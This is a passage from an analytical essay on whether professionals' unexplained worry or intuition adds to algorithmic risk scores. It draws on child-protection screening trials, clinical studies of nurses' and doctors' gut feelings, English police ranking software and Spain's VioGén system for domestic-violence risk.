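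It also tests only one rule. A model that included the allegation, or one designed to predict injuries rather than removals, might do better. The researchers calculated what would happen if staff could know in advance which children would suffer the most harm and investigate them. If investigations are very effective, this impossible rule would do better than the staff did with the tool. There is room for a better model, but the calculation doesn't show whether anyone could build it.

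When staff couldn't see the scores, children who scored 20 but whom they didn't investigate went on to suffer harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When staff could see the scores, the figure was only about 0.1, although the difference between the two is not quite conclusive (p = 0.070). Staff who could see the scores therefore seem to have been fairly safe in overriding them, so making high scores binding and forcing staff to investigate these children would probably have prevented little harm.

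The fairness results need fewer assumptions, because the researchers only had to count the children the rule would have selected for investigation. The rule would have led to more investigations of Hispanic children and children from low-income families than staff carried out on their own. The researchers found no sign that these extra investigations would have made those children safer than the staff's decisions with the tool did.

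These findings do not isolate the effect of tacit knowledge. The staff heard the allegation, which was not included in the score, and they considered the law and the likely benefit of a visit. These advantages could explain the whole result even if the staff's intuitions were unreliable.

### A less favourable result for staff

Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a similar tool in a large county in the western United States and were more critical of staff. They used 129,479 records from 2020 to 2023, one for each child on each referral. They report that staff decisions failed to predict which children would be removed from home within two years, and that a rule based on the score would have done better. Giving staff the score led them to investigate fewer low-scoring children but not more high-scoring ones. Its effects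 were small and faded with time.

This conflicts less with the Colorado trial than it seems to, because the model was built to predict removal, while staff had to decide whether a new allegation met the legal standard for an investigation. The researchers acknowledge that the allegation was not among the model's inputs. A score can easily predict removals better than the staff who see it, even if those staff are better at preventing injuries.

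The study's methods also call for caution. The score was available to morning teams but not afternoon teams. The abstract says the researchers compared how the difference between these teams changed after the tool was introduced, but the discussion of limitations says unreliable time records made such a comparison impossible. The results on new referrals also conflict. Use of the tool is associated with fewer new referrals over two years in one table and with more in another. Vaithianathan also led the development of this family of tools, although the same is true of the wider research programme that included the Colorado trial.

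Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could presume every high-scoring referral needs an investigation unless the team gives reasons for closing it. This might stop some careless overrides, but their data can't show whether overrides with stated reasons are more accurate than those without.

### Comparing overrides with and without reasons

To find out, an agency would have to record at the time of each override whether the worker could give a reason. It could then test the unexplained overrides separately. Researchers could also use the test that Alur and colleagues applied to emergency doctors, matching cases on the facts that workers gave as reasons as well as on the data behind the score. If the workers' decisions still helped to predict outcomes, the workers would have known something beyond the facts they stated.

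Suppose staff close 400 referrals with a score of 20, where the average risk of removal is 35 per cent. They give a checkable fact as the reason for closing 200 of them and no reason for the other 200. If 30 children in the first group and 70 in the second are later removed, the stated facts were useful and the unexplained judgements were no better than picking at random. If 30 children are removed in each group, the unexplained judgements deserve much more respect.

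Even this test would be flawed, because closing a referral can itself make removal less likely. Having staff rate how worried they are about each child would reduce the problem, provided they also rated the children they are legally required to investigate. Those children are all investigated, so the agency can compare the ones who worried staff with the ones who didn't.

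## Clinical studies that record an unexplained worry

In several studies, nurses and family doctors recorded how worried they were about a patient before anyone knew how the illness would turn out, and they didn't have to give a reason. This is close to the rating exercise suggested for child-protection staff. Recording the worry first avoids the main weakness of the interviews with neonatal nurses and fire commanders, who already knew the outcome when they described what they had noticed. It also lets researchers count false alarms.

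### Nurses' ratings at the Mayo Clinic

*The fifth vital sign?* (Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues, 2019) reports on two medical and two surgical units at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota. About 150 staff helped design a five-point scale called the Worry Factor. A score of 0 or 1 meant the nurse did not think the patient was getting worse, and scores from 2 to 4 meant growing worry or certainty that the patient was. Nurses scored every patient at the start of a shift and again if their worry changed. The scores stayed out of the medical record, and the researchers had not explicitly told the doctors about them, though a nurse could mention a score on the phone.

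The forms covered 3,185 patients and 31,159 patient-shifts (one patient during one shift), and high scores were rare. In that time there were 169 emergencies: 76 transfers to intensive care, 7 resuscitations and 86 calls to the rapid response team, clinicians who come to the ward when a patient is deteriorating fast.

| Worry score | Patients given this score at the start of a shift | Rises to this score during a shift | Nurse called a doctor or other prescriber after the rise | Prescriber came to the bedside |
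|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 613 | 1,025 | 93% | 29% |
| 3 | 70 | 313 | 97% | 38% |
| 4 | 12 | 92 | 98% | 43% |

How much a score like this should change a forecast depends on its likelihood ratio, which here compares how often nurses worry about patients who have the outcome and patients who don't:

LR = P(worry | outcome) / P(worry | no outcome).

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate, a risk of 5 per cent, and that a nurse worries about 30 of those 50 (60 per cent) and 57 of the other 950 (6 per cent). The ratio of those shares is 10. Of the 87 patients she worries about, 30 deteriorate, so the risk for a patient she worries about is about 34 per cent. If she instead worries about 20 per cent of each group, the ratio is 1. Of the 200 patients she worries about, 10 deteriorate, which is still 5 per cent, so her colleagues learn nothing about a patient's risk from her worry.

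The calculation needs only a record of past worries and what happened afterwards, not the nurse's reasons. A doctor can therefore weigh an unexplained worry with a known ratio of 10 just as they would a blood test with the same ratio.

At the Mayo Clinic, a nurse's worry score of 3 or 4 had a likelihood ratio of 17.8 for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours, and a score of 4 had a ratio of 40.4. (The article's discussion wrongly gives the larger figure for scores of 3 or more.) Romero-Brufau and colleagues put the usual risk of transfer at 0.15 per cent a day, rising to 2.6 per cent after a score of 3 or 4 and 5.8 per cent after a 4. These percentages may be too low, because 76 transfers in 31,159 patient-shifts of about eight hours come to roughly 0.7 per cent a day. If the ratios hold, the risk would then be about 12 per cent after a score of 3 or 4 and 23 per cent after a 4. By either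 estimate, most patients with these scores did not go to intensive care within a day.

Transfer is also a flawed measure, because a worried nurse almost always phoned someone, and the call may have led to the transfer. The researchers therefore asked three reviewers to judge whether the patient had been deteriorating in 492 cases where a nurse had given a score of 3 or 4, or had given a 2 and asked a prescriber to come. The reviewers had not treated the patient and did not know the score. A majority agreed with the nurse in 380 cases, or 77 per cent. This is better evidence than the transfers, though the reviewers could read the whole record, and what the doctors did next may have swayed them. The majority agreed with nurses who had less than a year's experience in 68 per cent of their cases, and with the other nurses in 79 per cent.

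A second nurse, usually in charge of the ward, independently scored some of the patients. The two nurses agreed on whether the patient was deteriorating in 93 per cent of these 611 double ratings. But nurses thought nearly all patients were stable, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two nurses who each flagged 2 patients in 100 at random would agree 96 per cent of the time. Unless the patients with two ratings were unusually ill, the 93 per cent figure doesn't show that nurses worry about the same people.

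### Family doctors and sick children

Nobody asked the Mayo nurses for their reasons, so they may have had good ones for many of their scores. A Belgian study came closer to isolating worry that clinicians could not explain. Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012), in *Clinicians’ gut feeling about serious infections in children*, analysed 3,890 visits by children with acute illnesses to family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders. At the end of each visit, before any test results, the doctor separately recorded whether the child seemed seriously ill, judging by the history and examination, and whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were not sure why.

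Only 21 of the children spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection, most often pneumonia. The most informative group is the 3,369 children whose illness did not seem serious on examination. Six of them turned out to have a serious infection.

| Children who did not seem seriously ill | Serious infection | No serious infection |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor had a gut feeling | 2 | 44 |
| Doctor had no gut feeling | 4 | 3,319 |

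The likelihood ratio is (2/6) ÷ (44/3,363), or 25.5. The risk was 0.2 per cent overall and 4.4 per cent among children who prompted a gut feeling. But the ratio depends on two children, and would have been about 15 if one of them had recovered at home. Its margin of error runs from 7.9 to 82. Even a ratio of 7.9 would make the feeling worth heeding.

Doctors did not refer 9 of the 21 seriously infected children at the first visit, although they had a gut feeling about 4 of the 9. One was a five-year-old with a normal temperature who was drowsy and didn't laugh. The doctor suspected a stomach virus and a cold, but the child later went into hospital with a bacterial infection of the lymph vessels.

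Van den Bruel and colleagues also looked for what set off the feeling when the examination was reassuring. It was more likely when the child had convulsions, had lost weight or didn't laugh. A high temperature had no detectable effect. A parent's concern that this illness was unlike earlier ones was one of the strongest influences, multiplying the odds of a gut feeling by about 36. However, the researchers had told the doctors beforehand that an unusually anxious mother might prompt such feelings, which could have strengthened the link.

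If a doctor's gut feeling is mostly a response to a parent's worry, the doctor could give a reason for it, such as "his mother says he has never been like this." The parent's own worry may still be tacit. She has watched the child through every previous cold but may be unable to say what is different this time.

More experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings of this kind, and their feelings were no more accurate than those of junior colleagues. The odds of having one fell by about 5 per cent for each year since qualifying. The Dreyfus brothers' model of skill, which holds that experts rely more on intuition than beginners do, would predict the opposite. The Belgian researchers suggest that doctors gradually learn what triggers their gut feelings and include it in their ordinary assessment. The Mayo results on experience don't contradict this, because nurses there gave one overall score for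 worry, whether or not they could explain it.

### Turning worry into a checklist

If experienced doctors can learn what troubles them, perhaps researchers can write it down for everyone. Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies of nurses on general wards. They collected 170 descriptions of what had made nurses worry, merged them into 37 signs and grouped those under 10 indicators:

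- changes in breathing
- changes in circulation, such as pale or clammy skin
- changes in temperature
- changes in mental state
- agitation
- pain
- a recovery that is not going as expected
- a patient who says that he feels unwell or senses impending doom
- the nurse's own impression, such as an odd look in the patient's eyes
- knowing that something is wrong without a rationale.

Most of these are easy to put into words once someone asks, which fits Harry Collins's view that much tacit knowledge is tacit for no deep reason. Several overlap with vital signs that hospitals already measure, though nurses often worried about changes too small to trigger an alarm.

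Of the 18 studies, 13 were based on what nurses told researchers, and the last indicator appears in 11 of these. It appears in none of the other five, which analysed actual calls to a rapid response team in which worry was the stated ground. Nurses may have found or invented a reason by the time they called, or the records may have had no place for "I just know". Nurses without a reason may also not have called. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) cites a hospital where worry rather than a measured trigger prompted nearly a quarter of rapid response calls. It also cites a study in which many nurses did not call the team even though they were concerned and knew that the patient met the official criteria.

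Douw's group turned the review into the Dutch-Early-Nurse-Worry-Indicator-Score. Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, list its nine indicators, which are the first nine of the ten above. The score omits the tenth, knowing without a rationale, although it was built to capture nurses' intuition. Even so, Romero-Brufau and colleagues report that, in a study of surgical patients, it improved on calling criteria based on vital signs alone.

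A group led by Filip Haegdorens published the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale in 2023. Nurses rate features such as facial expression, gaze, skin colour and odd behaviour as absent (0), present (1) or very present (2). The total runs from 0 to 18, and a score of 5 or more counts as high risk. The scale's developers found that it outperformed the National Early Warning Score, the standard British score based on vital signs.

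Zhao and colleagues object that the scale doesn't define the difference between "present" and "very present", so the nurse must fall back on the judgement that the scale was supposed to make explicit. They also point out that a change in skin colour is harder to see on dark skin, and that the data came from a single hospital. These are fair objections to the scale's precision, but a nurse can still use it to tell a doctor that a patient scores 5 because of his gaze, colour and slow responses, and the doctor can go and look.

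### What remains after the reasons

A checklist might capture everything useful in a worry or leave something out. To find out, researchers need the likelihood ratio of worry among patients who are alike in every recorded respect. If x stands for the recorded signs, then

odds after = odds before × LR(x) × LR(worry | x),

where the last term compares how often nurses worry about patients with and without the outcome who share the same signs. Suppose that fast breathing has a ratio of 5 and that worry, considered by itself, has a ratio of 10. If nurses worry only because they see the fast breathing, the last term is 1, and a patient with a 5 per cent risk now has a risk of about 21 per cent. A doctor who multiplied by both 5 and 10 would arrive at 72 per cent, having counted the same breathing twice.

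The Mayo study can't supply this last term because its researchers didn't calculate an early warning score for their patients. They note that worry ranked patients better than most published early warning scores do, with an AUC of at least 0.92 for transfers to intensive care, and they infer that nurses must have used more than vital signs. But the published scores are a poor comparison because they were tested on other wards and against other outcomes.

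The Belgian study offers better evidence because it looks at children whose examination had reassured the doctor. The known features of the visit also accounted for only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be tacit knowledge, but it could equally be differences between nervous and relaxed doctors. There were only six serious infections among these children, too few for the researchers to test whether the feeling still predicted anything after accounting for each recorded sign.

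A much larger English study, *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, did make this adjustment. In it, 518 clinicians assessed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections. Gut feeling was associated with signs that the clinicians had also recorded, including pallor, wheeze and fast breathing. After the researchers allowed for other factors, it no longer predicted whether a child would get worse and come back, or go into hospital. Clinicians with a gut feeling referred more children to hospital, which should have strengthened the link with admission, so the lack of a link is stronger evidence against gut feeling as a predictor. However, they also prescribed more antibiotics, and if these prevented some children from getting worse, a correct gut feeling would have looked mistaken.

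*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling* also reported discouraging results, from a hospital emergency department. Neither a clinician's sense of alarm nor parents' concern that the illness was different significantly predicted serious bacterial infection. The researchers say that a larger study is needed. Children in an emergency department are also a more selected group than those in a family doctor's waiting room. If a family doctor has already referred the children who looked wrong, that impression will distinguish less well between them.

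Some evidence on the other side comes from patients whose measurements were misleading. A pulse oximeter, the clip on a patient's finger, sometimes shows a normal oxygen level when a blood test shows a shortage, and this happens more often in people with darker skin. The Dutch trade outlet ICT&health describes a 2024 study of COVID-19 patients by Kelly Gleason of Johns Hopkins. In the hours before a blood test revealed such a hidden shortage, nurses expressed concern 46 per cent more often than they did about stable patients, after allowing for other vital signs. The nurses seem to have noticed something that the oximeter missed. The effect is modest, though, because if 1.46 is treated as a likelihood ratio, a nurse's concern would raise a 5 per cent risk to about 7 per cent.

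These studies leave a smaller role for purely unexplained worry than the ratios of 17.8 and 25.5 suggest. Much of a worry's predictive value probably comes from signs that a nurse or doctor could name. The worry can still be useful on a busy ward, where nobody may have recorded those signs or added them up.

### Inferring concern from the chart

Nurses leave traces of worry without filling in a form. A nurse who is uneasy about a patient may take his blood pressure an hour early, check on him during the night or add a comment to a reading. On a paper chart, she could also circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* points out that electronic records lack such visible signals, and that colleagues rarely look at nurses' comments.

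The CONCERN system, whose name stands for Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (registered nurses), was designed to make these traces visible. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, explain how it works:

1. The system reads the nurses' entries for the past 24 hours. It looks for patterns such as how often they recorded observations, at what time of day, and what they decided about giving medicines.
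2. A model built from 217,166 earlier hospital stays estimates the risk that the patient will deteriorate in the next 24 hours. Deterioration here means death, cardiac arrest, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a call to the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care.
3. A green, yellow or red icon appears beside the patient's name on the list that doctors and nurses see when they log in. The system updates it every hour, and anyone on the team can open it to see what lies behind the colour.

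The trial took place in four hospitals in the north-eastern United States between 2020 and 2022. The researchers randomly assigned 37 units to display the icon and 37 to continue with usual care. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death was 36 per cent lower where staff could see the icon. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55 per cent of patients in those units died, compared with 0.95 per cent under usual care, or one fewer death for every 250 patients. Patients in the units with the icon also had slightly less sepsis and went home sooner. The preprint gives the reduction in length of stay as 11.2 per cent, but its own averages of 157.9 and 172.7 hours imply about 9 per cent.

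Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by 25 per cent, which Rossetti and colleagues interpret as earlier rescue. Transfers are an unreliable measure of how patients fare, because a transfer can be a sign that a patient is deteriorating or the reason the patient survives.

The transfers also complicate the count of deaths, because the analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event. A patient who went to intensive care and died there would count as a transfer, so more transfers would mean fewer recorded deaths even if nobody's life had been saved. But this can't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the units with the icon would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. They had 181 deaths and 505 transfers. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the 133-death difference.

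Nurses on the usual-care units presumably worried just as much and charted in the same way, but their colleagues had no summary of that concern. The trial therefore suggests that useful concern often exists on a ward without reaching or persuading the people who could act on it. It doesn't show that the concern was tacit, since a nurse who checks a patient every half-hour may know exactly why. The trial also had no units that displayed an ordinary early warning score in the same way, so some of the benefit could have come from having any prominent warning on the screen.

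Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, directly compared the two kinds of information using records of 63,285 intensive-care patients from American hospitals, about 5 per cent of whom died or had a cardiac arrest. One model used a simple score based on vital signs. Another used only how often nurses had recorded each kind of observation, not the readings themselves. Both made their forecasts 12 hours before the event or the patient's discharge.

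| Information used | AUC | Share of patients with the outcome whom it flagged | Share of its alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital-sign score | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| How often nurses charted | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

How often nurses took a pulse was thus about as informative as the score based on the pulse and other readings themselves. Combining the two helped, but better weighting of the vital signs could explain part of the gain, because the researchers fitted the combined model's weights to these patients, whereas the vital-sign score used fixed weights from elsewhere. Two of the co-authors also helped to develop CONCERN.

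Frequent charting is an imperfect sign of a nurse's intuition. A doctor may have ordered hourly checks, or a ward rule may require them after an abnormal reading. In those cases, the model is indirectly using the doctor's judgement or the vital signs.

### False alarms and missed cases

The Belgian doctors' gut feelings would have produced 22 false alarms for each serious infection caught. Whether that is too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If a gut feeling meant an ambulance, few health services would accept it. If it means that the child comes back the next morning, 22 unnecessary visits may be a small price for one child with pneumonia or meningitis. In general, acting on a worry is worthwhile when

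p × B > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the risk after the worry, B the benefit of acting when the patient is really ill and C the cost of acting when he isn't. With p at 4.4 per cent, B must be at least 22 times C.

Van den Bruel and colleagues therefore recommend a fairly modest response. A doctor with a gut feeling should examine the child fully, consult someone more experienced and tell the parents carefully what to watch for. Britain has adopted a similar principle for hospitals. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* describes Martha's Rule, introduced after a 13-year-old girl died of sepsis when staff had not acted on her family's concerns. The rule lets anyone who is alarmed, including a relative, call for an urgent clinical review.

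A child-protection agency could likewise treat an unexplained worry about a child with a low risk score as grounds for a phone call to the school or a second opinion. It would first need to measure the likelihood ratio for its own staff's worries. A ratio measured among ward nurses can't be applied to hotline staff, because ward nurses see many patients and soon learn what happens to them.

The case for downward overrides is much weaker. Nearly all these studies test whether worry predicts harm, but a caseworker who wants to close a referral scored 19 is relying on the absence of worry. In Belgium, clinicians had no gut feeling about four of the six missed infections, and the absence of a gut feeling lowered the risk only from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The emergency department study found that a clinician's sense of reassurance helped to rule out serious bacterial infection. But feeling reassured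 is different from not feeling alarmed, so an agency that wanted to rely on reassurance would have to record it separately.

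## How staff argue with scores at work

A caseworker who wants to close a high-scoring referral seldom has a form for recording how reassured she feels, so she has to persuade her colleagues or be persuaded by them. Researchers were able to listen to these conversations at meetings in Douglas County, but they rarely can elsewhere, so most of what they know about disputes with scores comes from interviews held afterwards.

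### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

The county filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its tool, and research assistants transcribed the 41 recordings that had saved properly, which cover 207 referrals. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see the score, so only some of the discussions include a score. Eiermann and colleagues analysed the transcripts twice, grouping caseworkers' comments about the scores by theme.

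Each team reviewed the family's past contact with the agency and the courts, read the new report, and then discussed whether to investigate. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this discussion, so the caseworkers had already formed an opinion when they saw it, though only recently. A referral took about 12 minutes on average, including just under 3 for the first discussion.

When the score agreed with the team, nobody questioned it. Caseworkers said it "makes sense" or "sounds about right" and went on to the next referral. They found scores in the middle of the 20-point scale of little use. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score later left home, which would have given the 12 a definite meaning, but the teams discussed only the score.

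Scores that surprised the teams led to longer discussions, in which caseworkers made three kinds of objection:

- The tool relied too heavily on history. One team defended closing a referral scored 19 by saying that the parents' drug or alcohol problems were "from the past" and that the agency had already investigated them.
- It gave certain facts too much weight. A team blamed one high score on the parents' drinking, and pointed out that they had been sober for two weeks.
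- It lacked context. In four cases, teams closed a referral because the family already had a social worker or the parents had already been referred to a counsellor. In another, a worker thought the score reflected old allegations against a parent with whom the child no longer spent the night.

The researchers found only two cases in which a surprising score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to the child's cuts, which could have come from scratching, and urged the others to reconsider. In the other, a team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open case on the child. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team messaged the colleagues handling that case to suggest a joint investigation.

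Eiermann and colleagues also used logistic regression to test whether higher scores went with more investigations, and found no association. Each extra point on the score changed the log-odds of an investigation by −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72). But the estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.10 to 0.06 per point. Over the 19 points from the bottom of the scale to the top, that interval is consistent with anything from a fall of about 85 per cent in the odds of an investigation to a tripling.

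The regression also doesn't isolate the score's influence. If the teams had ignored the tool but worried about the same families, families with high scores would still have been investigated more often. If there really was no association between scores and investigations, the teams were mostly investigating families other than those the tool ranked highest. That would fit the later Colorado trial, in which staff also investigated high-scoring children hardly more often than others.

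### Whether the reasons came before the doubt

Eiermann and colleagues describe the objections as rationalisations, partly because a team had its reasons for a decision before it opened the score but could only explain afterwards why the score differed. Such an explanation can still be sound. One team wanted to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with their mother. A caseworker guessed that the score would have been a 1 without the family's criminal record, because the tool didn't take the injury into account. The tool did leave out the injury, which was a good reason to investigate.

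The same caseworker was wrong about the criminal record, which the tool didn't use either. In another meeting, someone explained a low score by saying that the family's only history was one drink-driving charge, which the tool had no access to. These explanations resemble those of the shoppers who chose among identical stockings and gave plausible reasons that could not have been the real ones. But the caseworkers were explaining a tool's output rather than their own behaviour, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training materials. Their misunderstanding of the tool doesn't mean that they misunderstood the families.

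The teams discounted only the scores they disagreed with, which is better evidence of rationalisation. Every score left out the current allegation, so if this omission had determined how far the teams trusted the tool, they would also have discounted the scores that matched their own judgement.

Some of this is reasonable, because surprising results are worth checking harder for errors. Anyone whose bathroom scale reads 20 kilograms will suspect the scale, but will accept a reading close to last week's. It is also reasonable to become a little less sure of one's own view, but the transcripts contain few signs of that. In one exchange, a worker guessed that a score would be 8, and a colleague reported that it was 15. The first worker asked about the family's history, heard that it was "not too bad", and decided to "stick with 8", now treating a guess about the tool's output as a rival rating.

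Even a team that took every score seriously would seldom have reversed its decision. Suppose a team thinks a child has a 20 per cent chance of needing an investigation, and a score of 20 is twice as common among children who need one as among those who don't. A score of 20 then raises the chance to 33 per cent. If the team investigates only when the chance is above 50 per cent, its decision stays the same. Two reversals therefore don't prove that the teams ignored the scores. But two would be surprisingly few if many referrals had been close calls, and the researchers did find that most referrals contained ambiguous evidence.

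The transcripts show how little the caseworkers had to spell out, though not what they noticed and left unsaid. The teams trusted reports from doctors and police officers more than those from adults in the middle of a divorce. They also shared a sense of how parents under strain usually behave and what children can manage at different ages. Harry Collins would call much of this collective tacit knowledge. When a worker mentioned the small pieces of soap, her colleagues could supply the rest of the argument, but a judge or a newspaper reporter might not have been able to.

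### What staff tell interviewers

Thea Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* (2021) reports 13 interviews with practitioners at four sites in Britain and the United States. Staff at only two of the sites were using a tool in their daily work, and the others described what they expected to do. Nine of the 13 were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool, five said it made no difference to them, and one deferred to it. Some people fitted more than one description.

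Staff who ignored the tools often thought they noticed things no database contained. One listed what she looks for on a home visit: whether the electricity is on, whether there is food in the fridge, whether the carpet is sticky, how fast people talk and whether they make eye contact. Like the neonatal nurses, she could name her cues when asked. She doubted that a tool would have such information. But her team already had an optional tool, which she didn't use, and it drew on case notes. If a colleague had written down the sticky carpet, the tool's score might already have reflected it.

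In general, people who ignored the tools understood them less well than people who combined them with their own judgement. There were too few interviews to tell whether poor understanding led to distrust or whether people who distrusted a tool did not learn about it. Snow found no link with years of experience.

Some practitioners distrusted their own intuitions. One said that long service in social work builds "a high tolerance for neglect", and that a tool helped her reflect. Another used it as a check when a family came up again and she was tempted to close the case without much thought. They had reason to distrust their intuitions. Snow gave everyone a story similar to Molly's second, in which a low-scoring boy resembles a child whose abuse the agency had missed a week earlier. Several said they would treat the boy's case more cautiously because of the other child. Seven of the nine who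 combined the tool with their own judgement showed some bias of this kind, though Snow acknowledges that learning from a recent mistake can be rational.

High scores seem to create concern more easily than low scores remove it. The one person who deferred to a tool said that she would investigate a child with five risk flags even if her own dealings with the child had not worried her. Nobody described closing a case against their own judgement because of a low score. Both reversals in Douglas County were also towards more action.

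In *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) interviewed hotline staff in Allegheny County and observed them at work. Their findings suggest that how much staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family and believed about the tool, and also on pressures and incentives within the agency.

### Police officers and the question "Why didn't you do it?"

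Pressure of this kind is plainest in an English police force that ranks everyone in its database of suspects and offenders. Marciniak (2022), in *Algorithmic policing*, explains how the ranking works. The software estimates each person's risk of reoffending from their offences in the past two years. It also adds up harm points for all the offences in their career, such as 100 for a murder and 40 for a burglary. The score is

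score = risk of reoffending × total harm points.

A man with five burglaries has 200 harm points, twice as many as a man whose only crime is a murder. An officer who objects to that ranking may accept the forecast of reoffending but disagree with how the force weighs different crimes.

Marciniak interviewed seven officers in 2018. Most of them liked the software, since the force had put him in touch with its keenest users. They valued the scores partly because they made decisions easier to defend. In meetings about how to use staff, senior officers treated the scores as a reference point, and anyone who wanted to ignore a score had to justify doing so. A chief inspector dreaded the day when something went wrong and someone pointed to a high score and asked, "It was there. Why didn't you do it?"

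Officers didn't have to act on every high score. The chief inspector thought it was enough to look at a score, see that it came from old offences and decide to do nothing. In one case, officers found that a woman's score had risen because police had arrested her with more than 20 other people in a murder inquiry. Nobody had charged her, and the officers took her off the list of priorities.

In both examples, the officer had a reason that a colleague could check in the files. A neighbourhood sergeant praised good local officers because they could "not just say it's wrong, but why the data doesn't collect it." By that standard, an officer can win the argument with private information but not with tacit knowledge alone. Someone who can't state their reasons is at a disadvantage when arguing against a score that looks precise and documented, whether or not the score is right.

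Staff may also stop using a model's predictions when others ask for the reasons behind them. Marciniak cites research by Waardenburg and colleagues (2022) on police analysts who received computer predictions of where crime would occur. The analysts largely abandoned the predictions because their managers wanted to know why an area needed attention.

Officers in the English force still relied on intuition when they used the scores. The list had more high-scoring people than officers could deal with, and new names were added every few weeks. The chief inspector had no policy for choosing among them and said that "it's done on gut, gut instinct". Officers had to explain why they ignored a score, but apparently not why they chose one high-scoring person over another.

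### Spain's VioGén

Spanish police use a score to decide how much protection to give women who report violence by a partner or former partner. The system, called VioGén, has operated since 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own police forces. An officer interviews the woman, consults records and witnesses, and answers a list of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the attacks have become worse in the past six months. A formula weights the answers and rates the risk that the man will attack her again. At the lowest risk levels, police mainly make follow-up calls, while at the highest they may guard the woman around the clock.

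In 2024, officials said that police accept VioGén's score about 95 per cent of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her*. The newspaper adds that officers are trained to overrule the score when the evidence requires it. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) says officers can raise the score by hand if they see a higher risk, but mentions no power to lower it. It also cites a 2014 study in which officers left the score unchanged in 95 per cent of cases. The figure stayed the same even though the ministry changed the form and formula between 2014 and 2024. Officers may have behaved consistently for a decade, or officials may have repeated an old number.

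A new version, VioGén 2, came into use in 2025 under rules set out in the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), signed that January. Its protocol has four levels of risk, down from five, according to El Español's *Casi siete mujeres al día entran en el sistema VioGén en Málaga* (2026). El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) reviews the first year and describes faster software and the participation of more institutions, but mentions no change to officers' power to alter a score. It is safest to treat the 95 per cent figure and the power to raise scores as facts about the older system.

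The ministry told El País that it would thoroughly revise the risk indicators during 2026. It had not finished by December. On 1 December, the interior minister announced a forthcoming assessment that would include attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy, economic control, digital harassment and cruelty to pets, but ministry sources said it was "still in development" (RTVE, *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"*, 2026). By then the government was a caretaker, and Borraz (2026) writes in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the next government will have to put the new protocol into effect.

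The planned indicators show how a professional's reason for doubt can later become part of a score. In 2016, Stefany González Escarraman told police near Seville that her husband had punched and choked her. VioGén rated her risk negligible, and about a month later he killed her. A VioGén official now says that in cases of physical violence, attempted strangulation is the main indicator of lethal violence. An officer alarmed by the choking in 2016 would have had good reason to raise the score.

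### Why 95 per cent acceptance says little about doubt

The acceptance rate is compatible with officers suppressing their doubts and obeying the computer, but also with very different states of mind. The table gives three invented possibilities for 100 cases, assuming that officers can raise a score but not lower it.

| What the officer thinks and does | Officers rarely doubt | Officers often think the score too high | Officers hide their worries |
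|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the score | 95 | 80 | 75 |
| Thinks it too low and raises it | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Thinks it too low but leaves it | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Thinks it too high and has to leave it | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| **Scores left unchanged** | **95** | **95** | **95** |

Officers may well agree with the score often, because it comes from answers they have just given rather than from unfamiliar records, as in Douglas County. Most cases are also rated low risk. On 30 September 2026, 89,349 of the 106,972 active cases, or about 84 per cent, were at that level, according to Europa Press' *Interior detecta en VioGén 106.972 casos activos*. An officer who privately considered nearly every case low risk would therefore agree with the system most of the time without deferring to it.

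Officers may also express a doubt before the score appears. Marciniak cites studies of offender managers who chose what data to enter so that the scores matched their own judgement. A Spanish officer who is uneasy about a man could do something similar by answering "yes" to a borderline question about his jealousy. The record would show an accepted score, although the officer's intuition had helped to produce it.

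Staff shortages are another possible explanation. A higher risk level brings patrols and closer monitoring, and a police union told The New York Times that some officers are each responsible for more than 100 victims. An officer might think a woman is in more danger than her score suggests but leave the score unchanged because no one is free to patrol her street, rather than because the officer trusts the algorithm.

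The ministry could find out how much officers doubt the scores by asking them to enter their own estimate before the score appears. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences decisions, recommends a similar approach. Douglas County's teams already worked in this order, and they kept nearly all their decisions after seeing the score. This order would reveal disagreement, but it might also make people more attached to their first opinion.

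### What Spanish officers could have learned

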